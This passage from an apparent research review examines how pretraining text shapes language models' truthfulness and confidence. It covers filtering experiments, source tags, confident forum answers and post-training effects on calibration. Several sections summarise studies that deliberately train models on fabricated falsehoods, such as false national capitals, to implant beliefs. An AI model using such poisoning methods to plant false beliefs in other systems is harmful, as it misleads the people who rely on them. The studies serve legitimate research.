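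The second stage trained the model only on new definitions, with no questions to show which were right. The model still learned more from definitions with the reliable tag, as measured by its later answers to questions about the new aliases. The difference was small but statistically significant. It appeared in models with a billion parameters or more and grew with model size.

The researchers also tested tags that weren't perfectly reliable. When a tag was right 95% of the time, the model learned its wrong definitions better than the correct definitions from a tag that was usually wrong. So a source's reliability can make a model more likely to learn its false claims. But the effect depended on details such as word order, and on one test the model learned even better from a completely new tag than from the reliable one, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain.

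In both experiments, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training text, since the models had no other access to the facts. A homework site that shares a common misconception with many other sites would look reliable on that subject.

### Putting the source in the training text

Most corpora leave out a page's address, so the model has to infer the source from the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They left the names out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on text from the DCLM corpus, scored 38.5% on TruthfulQA, compared with 35.2% for a model trained normally. This difference doesn't show any special effect on truthfulness,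 because training normally on 50% more text gave 37.8%, and each figure comes from a single training run.

A more telling result came from adding a domain name to the prompt. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. With no address it scored 54.7%. Nobody had told the model which site was more accurate. (Deferring to an expert whom a user names in a question is a separate matter, and a form of sycophancy.)

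Replacing the domain names with meaningless codes worked about as well in training, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the names mainly serve to group pages from the same source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that adding web addresses sped up learning, while adding a page's educational quality score, or its topic and format, made no noticeable difference. So a model seems to benefit more from a page's source than from a classifier's output. In an experiment with artificial languages, however, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with source labels did worse on short prompts, which gave them too little text to infer the missing label.

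A domain name also can't separate a good answer from a bad one on the same site. In the invented homework thread, the confident wrong reply and the hesitant right one would have the same label.

### One false fact, repeated

Other researchers insert a falsehood on purpose and measure how far it spreads. They usually start from a finished model and continue its training on documents written for the experiment. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), these documents implanted a false fact much better when they were consistent with each other and stated it directly. Making them more realistic mattered much less. Attributing the claim to well-known institutions, or removing every sign of authority, also made little difference. All the documents here made the same claim, so these results needn't conflict with the experiments on trusted sources, where two sources disagreed and the model had a reason to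 tell them apart.

Training on a falsehood can have a lasting effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared models trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact with models given the false facts in their prompts. The trained models were less likely to abandon the falsehood when a user argued against it.

However, a model that repeats a falsehood doesn't necessarily use it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight existing models on text that included 1,000 false statements about each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For comparison, they trained copies on the same text with the true capitals. They tested the models directly, by comparing the probabilities of the true and false capitals at the end of a sentence, and indirectly, through a game.

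In the game, a board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model can't see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. These are the results for four of the eight models:

| Model | Favored the false capital in the direct test | False capital chosen in the game, true → false training | True capital chosen in the game, true → false training |
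|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

After false training, all eight models favored the false capital in 95.8 to 100% of direct tests, but the training raised the false capital's share of game choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The game's fixed rule explains some of the gap, because it can correct any single wrong answer. But even on single questions whose answers differed between the two capitals, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the answer that fit the false one only 42% of the time, compared with about 28% after truthful training. The direct tests closely resembled the training sentences, while the game questions did not, so the models may have learned the wording of the false claim better than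 the claim itself.

The falsehoods also caused other kinds of errors. Gemma-2-9B chose the true capital 26.4 points less often, but the false capital only 10.3 points more often. In the remaining cases it chose an unrelated city, apparently because some of its answers fitted the true capital and some the false one. A broad benchmark can miss this kind of damage. Training on false text lowered Qwen3.5-9B's MMLU score by only 0.3 points more than training on truthful text did.

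Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair models by training them on the true capitals. Where false statements had replaced true ones, the models' direct answers recovered almost completely, but the models chose the right city in only 10.8% of games, worse than random guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements chose it in 88.4% of games after the same extra training. Where false statements had appeared beside true ones, the repaired models were right in 82.7% of games. Forum mistakes also usually appear alongside correct answers, so this last result is probably the better guide to the harm they do.

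Another experiment used real posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. After training on the posts, a model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the figure of 183. In a follow-up, models trained on passages with the correct count of 24 still made the false claim in 58% of answers if the passages used the words "arrests for arson". So a model could learn the misleading story without learning its best-known number. The samples were small, with three training runs for each version of the text.

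False statements can be useful if the text marks them as false. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) trained four assistant models on data that was 5% false claims paired with fact-checkers' corrections. The models' average accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. The researchers didn't train any models on the other 95% alone, so some of the gain may have come from that data. Still, the result suggests that it matters whether a forum mistake and its correction stay together. Dolma usually separates them because it makes every Reddit post its own document.

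### Slips and shared misconceptions on forums

If these results carry over to real forums, scattered mistakes should do less harm than shared misconceptions. Students who slip while multiplying 17 by 24 might write 398, 418 or 428, so the correct answer, 408, can easily remain the most common. But students who think summer is warmer because the Earth is closer to the Sun all give the same wrong explanation, and neither deduplication nor voting reliably removes it.

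This is an inference, since none of these experiments used real forum answers, and most used small models or a short period of extra training. Pretraining text also contains textbooks and encyclopedias, which may outnumber the forum posts that explain the seasons wrongly. According to Krestnikov's results, the effect of a shared misconception depends on how often it appears relative to the correct answer across the whole corpus, so how often a forum is wrong could be a poor guide to its effect on the model. The risk that a model learns a misconception should be greatest for questions that people discuss mainly on forums.

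A direct test would start with real forum questions whose answers experts have checked. Researchers could build two corpora with the same questions, the same correct answers and the same number of wrong ones. In one corpus the wrong answers to each question would all differ, and in the other they would all express the same misconception in different words. The wrong answers would need to match in length, style and confidence across the corpora, since confident wording might have its own effect. The researchers could then train a model from scratch on each corpus and compare how often each gets the original questions wrong, and how often it gets related problems wrong. Varying the proportion of wrong answers would show how common a misconception must be before a model adopts it. Repeating the test with corrections in the same document as the mistakes would show whether keeping threads whole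 helps prevent the model from learning those mistakes.

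## Are models trained on filtered text more accurate and more truthful?

Experiments that change a web filter and retrain a model show that moderate quality filtering usually makes the model more accurate on standard tests. They show much less about truthfulness because they rarely test for it. A model can improve on tests of school science and sentence completion and still repeat popular misconceptions.

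### How strict should a filter be?

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on Common Crawl text filtered by a classifier like GPT-3's. The strictest filter discarded 93% of documents and the loosest 41%. Every model trained on 40 gigabytes of filtered text, so stricter filtering didn't reduce the amount of training data.

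Average accuracy on 13 tests rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. Some tests showed no clear trend, but on almost all the tests, the most strictly filtered text did not produce the best model. GPT-3's developers discarded about 98.7% of their documents.

Gao's explanation is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. The classifier favored pages resembling those that Reddit users link to, and a strict cut-off could favor superficial resemblance over quality. To check this, Gao measured how much of the filtered text resembled books. This share stayed roughly constant until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Nait Saada and colleagues later found that strict filters discard many of their own high-quality examples, which fits this explanation.

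Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters. For one set of experiments they scored the C4 corpus with a classifier that Google had used for its PaLM model, and removed different amounts of low-scoring text. They then trained each model to answer questions and tested it on question sets from several fields. These are the changes in score, in percent, compared with a model trained on all of C4:

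| Share of C4 kept | All fields | Academic | Biomedical | Common sense | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | +2.5 | +6.4 | +6.1 | +4.7 | −2.2 |
| 84% | +1.0 | −0.3 | +3.7 | +3.2 | −4.0 |
| 73% | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +1.9 | −3.5 |
| 46% | +0.7 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +2.0 | −6.7 |
| 73%, with the best text removed | −3.1 | −2.7 | −2.2 | +1.2 | +2.1 |

Removing the 9% of text that the classifier rated lowest helped most. Stricter filters still beat no filter on average, but by less, perhaps partly because they left less text. The classifier's ratings were a poor guide to which subjects would benefit from filtering. Filtering hurt performance on questions about books, which the classifier rated highly, and improved it on questions in academic and biomedical fields, whose text it rated poorly.

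### Removing one source at a time

Longpre and colleagues also trained nine models on the Pile, a corpus of 22 sources, leaving out a different group of sources each time. Removing Common Crawl lowered the average score the most, by 4.8%. Removing the "social" group, about 1% of the text, raised the average by 0.4%. Scores fell by 3.7% on web questions and 3.5% on common-sense questions, and rose by 3.5% on academic ones.

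The experiment is weak evidence about social text in particular, including whether it teaches common sense at the expense of academic knowledge. All nine models did worse than the model trained on the full corpus, both on common sense and on web questions, where the drop was 2.5% to 6.3%. Leaving out legal documents lowered performance on web questions by 2.9%, almost as much as leaving out social text. Since the researchers compared all nine with the same full-corpus model, an unusually good result for that one model would make every omission look harmful.

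### When unfiltered text wins

Developers filter partly because they lack the computing power to train on everything. Mohri and colleagues asked which text would produce the best model if computing power were unlimited. They trained models of several sizes on their sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, ranging from English pages only to the full DCLM-Baseline recipe. They varied the length of training and often repeated the same text many times. Their main measure was the average loss on three other collections: C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a set of machine-written texts.

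A model with 15 million parameters did better when trained on filtered text. Even after 100 billion tokens, training it on unfiltered text showed no sign of matching the results from four of the five filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, training on unfiltered text eventually gave better results than all five. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with a billion parameters trained on unfiltered text.

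The full DCLM recipe was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it keeps only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, and a model trained repeatedly on so little text soon stops learning from it. Mohri and colleagues therefore ran another test with 100 million tokens of text filtered by the recipe. Unfiltered text still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

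Mohri and colleagues also added deliberately bad text, including extra web pages with the words in random order. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most amounts of this shuffled text than without it, after about 11 billion tokens of training. They suggest that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together, which may help a model connect them.

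Larger collections need much more training before unfiltered text wins. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample to beat the RefinedWeb-style version, three passes over a sample of 2 billion tokens, and ten over one of 10 billion. To estimate what the full 240-trillion-token DCLM pool would need, the researchers used a standard approximation for the number of computing operations in a training run:

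C = 6NM

Here N is the number of tokens processed, counting repeats, and M is the number of parameters. The researchers extrapolated twice, once assuming 600 tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes over the text. In both cases, the crossing point was near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their figure of 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest pretraining runs, though they cite a forecast that such runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030.

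Four passes over 240 trillion tokens give N = 9.6 × 10¹⁴, so 10³⁰ operations would correspond to a model with roughly 170 trillion parameters. The projection is also a long extrapolation, since the largest sample in the experiments was 1/24,000 the size of the full pool. Mohri and colleagues accept that filtering remains important for developers with limited computing power.

### What a lower loss leaves out

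Most of the text used to measure loss has little to do with disputed facts, so a serious factual mistake can have almost no effect on the average. If one model gives the right word in a statement a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, the second model's loss on that word is higher by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. If such a word comes up once in 100,000 tokens, the average loss rises by only about 0.00002, compared with the experiment's best average of 3.37.

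A model can even get a lower loss by learning a misconception, if the misconception is common in the text used for testing. Mohri and colleagues also ran three multiple-choice tests, on school science, everyday physical tasks and social situations. The results were noisier but showed roughly the same trends. This is some evidence that unfiltered text can improve accuracy too, but none of the tests targets popular misconceptions.

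### Do web pages contradict exam answers?

Mohri and colleagues recognized that false text could be a special case. They expect a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough to learn the wrong capital, and Tian and Rizoiu's planted capitals did have this effect in direct tests. To see how common such text is, they searched Common Crawl for pages containing rare keywords from questions in four MMLU subjects. They then asked the language model GPT-5-mini whether each page supported the correct answer, refuted it, was merely related to the question, or was unrelated. These are the average numbers of pages:

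| Subject | Support | Refute | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 13.22 | 7.50 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 10.14 | 17.41 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 11.07 | 13.40 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 14.30 | 11.23 |

Supporting pages outnumbered refuting ones by at least 12 to 1 in every subject. Even unfiltered web text seems to be a good source for learning facts like these.

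But exam facts are a poor sample of what people get wrong. Exam questions test what students have learned, whereas TruthfulQA's questions target popular falsehoods. Searching for rare keywords makes the sample even less typical. Someone who uses a technical term from medical genetics has probably studied the subject. Someone who wrongly explains summer by the Earth's distance from the Sun needs only everyday words, so the search would miss most pages like that.

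The average can also be low even if the web is mostly wrong on a few questions. At 0.23 refuting pages per question, 100 questions would have 23 such pages, and they could all concern the same four or five questions.

Mohri and colleagues' own theory shows when a filter would help with a misconception. They assume that a large, well-trained model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant training examples. If p is the share with the right answer, the share after filtering is:

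p / (p + (1 − p)r)

Here r is the fraction of wrong examples that the filter keeps, divided by the fraction of right ones it keeps. Filtering raises the share of right examples only if r is below 1. Suppose 300 pages explain the seasons correctly and 700 incorrectly. If a filter keeps half of each, 150 correct pages and 350 incorrect ones remain, and the share of correct pages is still 30%. If it keeps 50% of the correct pages and 48% of the incorrect ones, that share rises only to 30.9%. Two points is about the largest gap between reliable and unreliable news outlets that Gururangan and colleagues' test could imply. A filter that selects for polish could lower the share of correct pages if the incorrect ones are more polished.

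### Useless text takes up training time

Mohri and colleagues' results don't mean that bad text is harmless at ordinary scales. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge small models could store, in bits per parameter, after training on artificial biographies. In one experiment, only an eighth of the training text was useful. The rest described people drawn from a pool so large, 100 million, that a model saw most of them at most once and learned almost nothing about them.

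When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, adding this junk cut the useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of up to 20. More training recovered most of the lost capacity. Compared with 100 exposures and no junk, capacity was lower by a factor of 3 after 300 exposures to each fact, and by a factor of only 1.3 after 1,000. This agrees with Mohri and colleagues' finding that bad text matters less as training continues.

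In one variation, the junk repeated the same 1,000 biographies and did no damage, so a model seems to use little capacity on text it has already learned. In another, each useful document started with a special marker. This reduced the loss of capacity at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and at 300 exposures the loss disappeared. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to a web address such as wikipedia.org.

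The junk biographies were useless, but they didn't contradict the useful ones. The experiment therefore shows that low-value text can reduce how much a model learns from useful text. It doesn't show whether the model would learn popular errors.

### Popular posts late in training

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) took four finished assistant models and trained them further on posts from Twitter (now X), followed by a short round of instruction training. The "junk" posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes combined. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens.

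One of the four models, Llama 3 8B, correctly answered 72.1% of a set of hard school science questions after training on the comparison posts and 57.2% after training on the junk. A version given the same instruction training but no posts scored 77.2%. On a test of finding the most common words in a long text, the scores were 83.7% with the comparison posts, 52.3% with the junk and 91.8% with no posts.

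Xing and colleagues then tested popularity and length separately. The gap on the science questions was 16.6 points when the two sets differed only in popularity, and 10 points when they differed only in length. So the shortness of popular posts can't fully explain the harm they did. After further instruction training with up to 50,000 examples, the damaged model still scored 17.3 points below the original. The researchers didn't test truthfulness, and many of the wrong answers came from failing to work through the question.

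These findings are a reason for caution about treating popularity as a sign of quality, as developers do when they set a minimum number of votes. But Xing and colleagues limit their findings to Twitter, where an angry reply counts as engagement. An upvote on a question-and-answer site is different because it at least sometimes reflects a judgment that the answer is correct.

The timing also matters, because the models were trained only on tweets at this stage, after they had already been trained as assistants. In pretraining, the same posts would be scattered among billions or trillions of other tokens. When Xing and colleagues instead defined junk as sensational or superficial content, replacing 20% of it with better posts removed the harm on the science questions. Under the popularity-and-length definition, recovery was more gradual.

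### Bad text can make later correction easier

A filter that improves a base model can still make the finished assistant worse. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, which supplied between 0% and 25% of the text. They kept the amount of C4 fixed, at about 20 billion tokens, so the 4chan posts didn't replace clean text. They then tried to make the models less toxic, either with further training or by shifting the models' internal activations as they wrote (steering). These are toxicity scores on prompts from a dataset called ToxiGen, where lower is better:

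| Later correction | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The 4chan posts made a model more toxic without correction but less toxic with it, although the difference after supervised fine-tuning was small. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough toxic text in its training data to represent toxicity separately from other concepts, so that later training can suppress it without disturbing much else. The benefit from steering peaked at about 10% 4chan data.

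False statements might work similarly, since Joshi and colleagues' small models seemed to compute both the true and the false answer. But toxic language is usually recognizable from its wording, whereas a wrong explanation of the seasons can look just like a right one. Nobody has shown that adding forum posts with uncorrected mistakes to the training data makes a model easier to correct.

### The few truthfulness scores

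Researchers who design filters to select accurate text usually don't test whether the resulting models are more truthful. One-billion-parameter models averaged 39.0% on nine tests when trained on pages that *Edu-QuRating* selected partly for accuracy, compared with 38.1% when trained on ordinary FineWeb-Edu text. None of the nine tests measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A second version of the filter, made by mistake, had a stricter requirement for teaching structure but a looser one for accuracy, and its model scored slightly higher, at 39.6%. A developer choosing by these tests would have picked the second version, although the difference between the two may be chance because each model was trained only once.

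Other recent work has the same gap. In *TBDFILTERING* (2026), Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues grouped similar pages and had a language model judge samples from each group. Filtering by these judgments improved models with up to 4 billion parameters on eight standard tests, none of which measures truthfulness. *RedPajama* (2024) compares filter rules mainly by combined scores, which can hide a change on any one test. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) does measure how often models make up facts after researchers remove incorrect claims, but they remove them from fine-tuning data rather than from the web text used in pretraining.

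The clearest exception is Gao and colleagues' study of web addresses, which lists TruthfulQA separately. These are results for models with 1.6 billion parameters:

| Training text | TruthfulQA | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| C4, 160 billion tokens | 32.0% | 50.5% |
| DCLM, 160 billion tokens | 35.2% | 55.7% |
| DCLM, filtered again with its own classifier | 37.8% | 56.0% |
| DCLM, 240 billion tokens | 37.8% | 56.7% |
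| C4 with web addresses, 160 billion tokens | 39.5% | 51.6% |

The second round of filtering, which kept the best-scoring 70% of a larger DCLM sample, raised the TruthfulQA score by 2.6 points, no more than training on 50% more text did. A model can also score higher on truthfulness without being more accurate overall. The model trained on C4 with web addresses had the best TruthfulQA score in the table but a lower average than any of the DCLM models.

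Some of these differences may be noise. When Gao and colleagues repeated the last tenth of the standard DCLM run with three different sets of text, TruthfulQA scores ranged from 34.7% to 35.5%. The repeats shared the first nine tenths of training, so completely separate runs would probably vary more. Letting the model attend to unrelated pages packed into the same training sequence moved the score to 36.7% without any change to the text.

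TruthfulQA scores are also hard to interpret for small models. During the standard run, the average of the ten tests rose from 48.7% after 16 billion tokens to 55.7% after 160 billion, while the TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1% to 35.2%. Larger models likewise scored lower in Lin and colleagues' tests. A filter that slowed a model's learning could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score without removing any misconceptions from the training text.

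## Do confident wrong answers in training text make models overconfident?

In the invented homework thread, the wrong reply sounds certain and the right one sounds doubtful. A model trained on many such threads could give wrong answers too high a probability, word its answers with more certainty than is justified, or both. The second fault can occur without the first. For example, a model may give an answer a probability of only 30% and still state it without qualification.

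Researchers therefore measure the two kinds of confidence differently. For probabilities, they use the values a model assigns to the possible answers, or ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up. For wording, they look for epistemic markers, phrases that signal certainty or doubt, such as "I'm sure" or "I think".

### Calibrated to the text, wrong about the world

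The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's N answers into M bins by confidence, for example 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. In each bin they compare the share of correct answers (acc) with the average confidence (conf), and then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it (n):

ECE = (n₁/N)·|acc₁ − conf₁| + … + (n_M/N)·|acc_M − conf_M|

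Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 40 right, and gives another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 points in the first bin and zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 points.

Suppose researchers ask a model 100 questions about popular myths. For each one, 60% of the relevant training pages repeat the myth and 40% give the true answer. A model that matches these shares exactly, as training pushes it to, gives the myth a probability of 60%. Its favored answer is then wrong every time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) on these questions is 60 points.

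A broader test could hide this completely. If the researchers add 150 questions on which 60% of pages give the right answer, the model will be 60% confident on all 250 questions and right on 150 of them, or 60%. Its ECE will fall to zero, although it will still get every myth wrong.

The tone of the pages plays no part in this calculation. All that matters is how many of them repeat the same wrong answer.

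Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why base models are often well calibrated even though nobody trains them to be. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers to a set of questions with two possible answers, but its answers match the training text only 60% of the time. Lowering its confidence to 60% would cut its average loss from 1.00 to 0.97 bits. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer.

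This explanation predicts good calibration for base models that answer in a word or a sentence, but not for post-trained models or for models that reason at length first and so can't predict their answers in advance. The researchers tested these predictions on models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Only the base models that gave short answers were reliably well calibrated.

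The argument assumes that the test questions resemble a reasonably large part of the training text. That is plausible for trivia, where most pages that give an answer give the right one. On questions that most pages get wrong, the same mechanism would make a model overconfident, because its confidence in an answer would match how often pages give that answer rather than how likely it is to be true.

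### Confident errors from text without errors

A base model can give confident wrong answers even if its training text contains none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved this by treating a model as a judge of statements. They imagined a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the judge often confuses valid statements with errors, the model must be giving errors too much probability, and so it must also write them fairly often. Leaving out some correction terms that are usually small, the result is:

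error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate

Some facts are especially hard to judge because they follow no pattern. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. A model's minimum error rate on such facts depends on the fraction of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

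This figure comes from a method Alan Turing devised to estimate how much a sample has missed. Suppose a corpus mentions people's birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. So many single mentions suggest that the corpus leaves out many other people's birthdays. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday questions of the same kind would concern someone whose birthday the corpus never gives. The model can only guess the answers to those questions, and a guess is right about once in 365 tries.

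The bound applies to well-calibrated models, as base models tend to be. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be a very poor model of its training text. Kalai and colleagues expect models trained on real corpora to have error rates above the bound, because models also copy the mistakes in their training text.

A model can make these errors even if its probabilities are calibrated. For a birthday it hasn't learned, it could give each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%, pick one, and write "Her birthday is March 4" in the same style it uses for Einstein's. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an assistant model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, although the prompt requested a date only if the model knew it. Anyone who asked only once would have seen a date with no sign of doubt.

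### Certainty and doubt on question-and-answer sites

Forums might still teach models to sound too sure of themselves. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted epistemic markers in the Stack Exchange part of the Pile. They found that phrases of certainty were more common in questions and phrases of doubt more common in answers. These are the counts per million words, along with what remains after leaving out the most common phrase of each kind:

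| Phrases | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty, all phrases | 279.6 | 103.7 |
| Certainty, without "I know" | 34.4 | 34.7 |
| Doubt, all phrases | 222.3 | 436.2 |
| Doubt, without "I think" | 60.1 | 133.5 |

The pattern for doubt holds either way, with answers containing about twice as many of these phrases as questions. The pattern for certainty depends on "I know", which people asking for help may use mainly to explain what they already understand. Without it, questions and answers contain phrases of certainty equally often.

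The phrases also don't always mean what they seem to. The researchers read samples by hand and found askers using "I'm sure" to admit ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", and answerers using "I think" to correct someone politely. Of 100 uses of "100%", 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 expressed complete certainty.

So explicit statements of certainty aren't common in Stack Exchange answers. But the count misses plain assertions. The wrong reply in the homework thread contains none of the counted phrases, yet it isn't hesitant. The researchers also didn't check which answers were correct, so the figures can't show whether people who hedge are right more or less often. A homework board may also differ from Stack Exchange.

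To test how these phrases affect a model's answers, the same researchers added 50 phrases to trivia questions, so that GPT-3 had to complete lines such as "What is the capital of France? I think it's". On 53 questions about capital cities, accuracy ranged from 14% with "We realize it's" to 100% with many other phrases. Across four sets of questions, accuracy averaged 47% after phrases expressing doubt and 40% after phrases expressing certainty. GPT-4 showed a smaller difference, with 82.2% accuracy after hedges and 79.3% after phrases such as "I'm certain".

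Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating forums, where a hedge often comes just before an answer. They ruled out one alternative, that unusual phrases confuse a model, because a phrase's predictability had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03). They didn't train a model on text with different phrases, so the link to forums is a hypothesis.

Some broader evidence suggests that models pick up their epistemic markers, the phrases that express certainty or doubt, from text. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) ranked these markers by their frequency in several corpora, including news, books, Reddit comments and scientific papers, and compared the rankings with those from six commercial models' answers. The rank correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.53. The researchers don't know whether the models were trained on any of these corpora. People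 and models might also favor the same phrases simply because they are common in English.

They also looked at four supervised fine-tuning datasets. In three, phrases of certainty outnumbered phrases of doubt, although many phrases were too ambiguous to classify. One of the three was OpenHermes 2.5, which the DCLM classifier uses as an example of high-quality text.

### Post-training makes probabilities less reliable

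If pretraining text were the main cause of overconfidence, base models should already show it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU. They tested the post-trained versions both with a plain prompt and in the chat format that assistants normally use. Calibration error, in percentage points, covers all four options for each question:

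| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained in chat | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% → 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% → 58.1% | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
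| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

After post-training, every model was more accurate but less well calibrated. Post-training alone added an average of 13.1 points to the calibration error, and the chat format added another 2.7. The base and post-trained versions of each model share the same pretraining, so confident forum posts in the pretraining data can't by themselves explain the increase.

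Models are overconfident partly because of how they treat their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Depending on how they asked, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own reply than when the same answer came from the user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced overconfidence without retraining.

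These results don't rule out pretraining text as a cause of some overconfidence. A base model could have an ECE of 4 points on exam questions, where web pages mostly support the right answer, and still be very overconfident about a popular myth.

Base models are also less well calibrated on some other tests. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested models on 7,731 facts. They compared the probability a model gave to a true sentence, such as one naming the country where a person died, with the probabilities it gave to versions naming other countries. Their variant of ECE, which puts equal numbers of answers in each bin, showed an error of 29.9 points for OPT-125M, a small base model, and 15.4 for the larger OPT-6.7B. Larger models in the same family were generally better calibrated, which the researchers attribute mainly to higher accuracy.

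More recent post-trained models were also overconfident, with errors of 11.4 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.3 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Taking into account five paraphrases of each sentence reduced Qwen3.5-9B's error to 3.4 points. Much of its apparent certainty therefore depended on the exact wording. Adding the epistemic marker "possibly" to the sentences usually brought a model's confidence closer to its accuracy, but adding "certainly" also reduced overconfidence in two post-trained Gemma 3 models.

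### Why assistants rarely hedge

Post-training changes how models express confidence in words, as well as the probabilities they assign. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared three versions of GPT-3: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one further trained on human preferences. When prompted to answer exam questions, the first two used more phrases of doubt than of certainty, while the third used more phrases of certainty. The base and assistant versions of Llama 2 models differed in a similar way.

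The researchers then examined a reward model, a program that learns from human ratings and scores an assistant's replies during training. They gave it questions about capital cities, each with only the opening of a reply. Plain openings such as "It's" scored an average of 4.03, phrases of certainty 0.82 and phrases of doubt −1.86. None of the openings named a city, so wrong answers can't explain the low scores for doubt.

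They also looked at the ratings used to train this reward model. Phrases of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they preferred. Phrases of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. So the raters did not favor expressions of certainty, but they did tend to reject hedged text. Some of the hedged answers may also have been worse in other ways, since the raters compared complete answers with different content.

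Removing hedges makes a model's answers sound confident, even without phrases like "I'm certain". Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of replies to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on plain openings, which expressed neither certainty nor doubt, nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on phrases of certainty. When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

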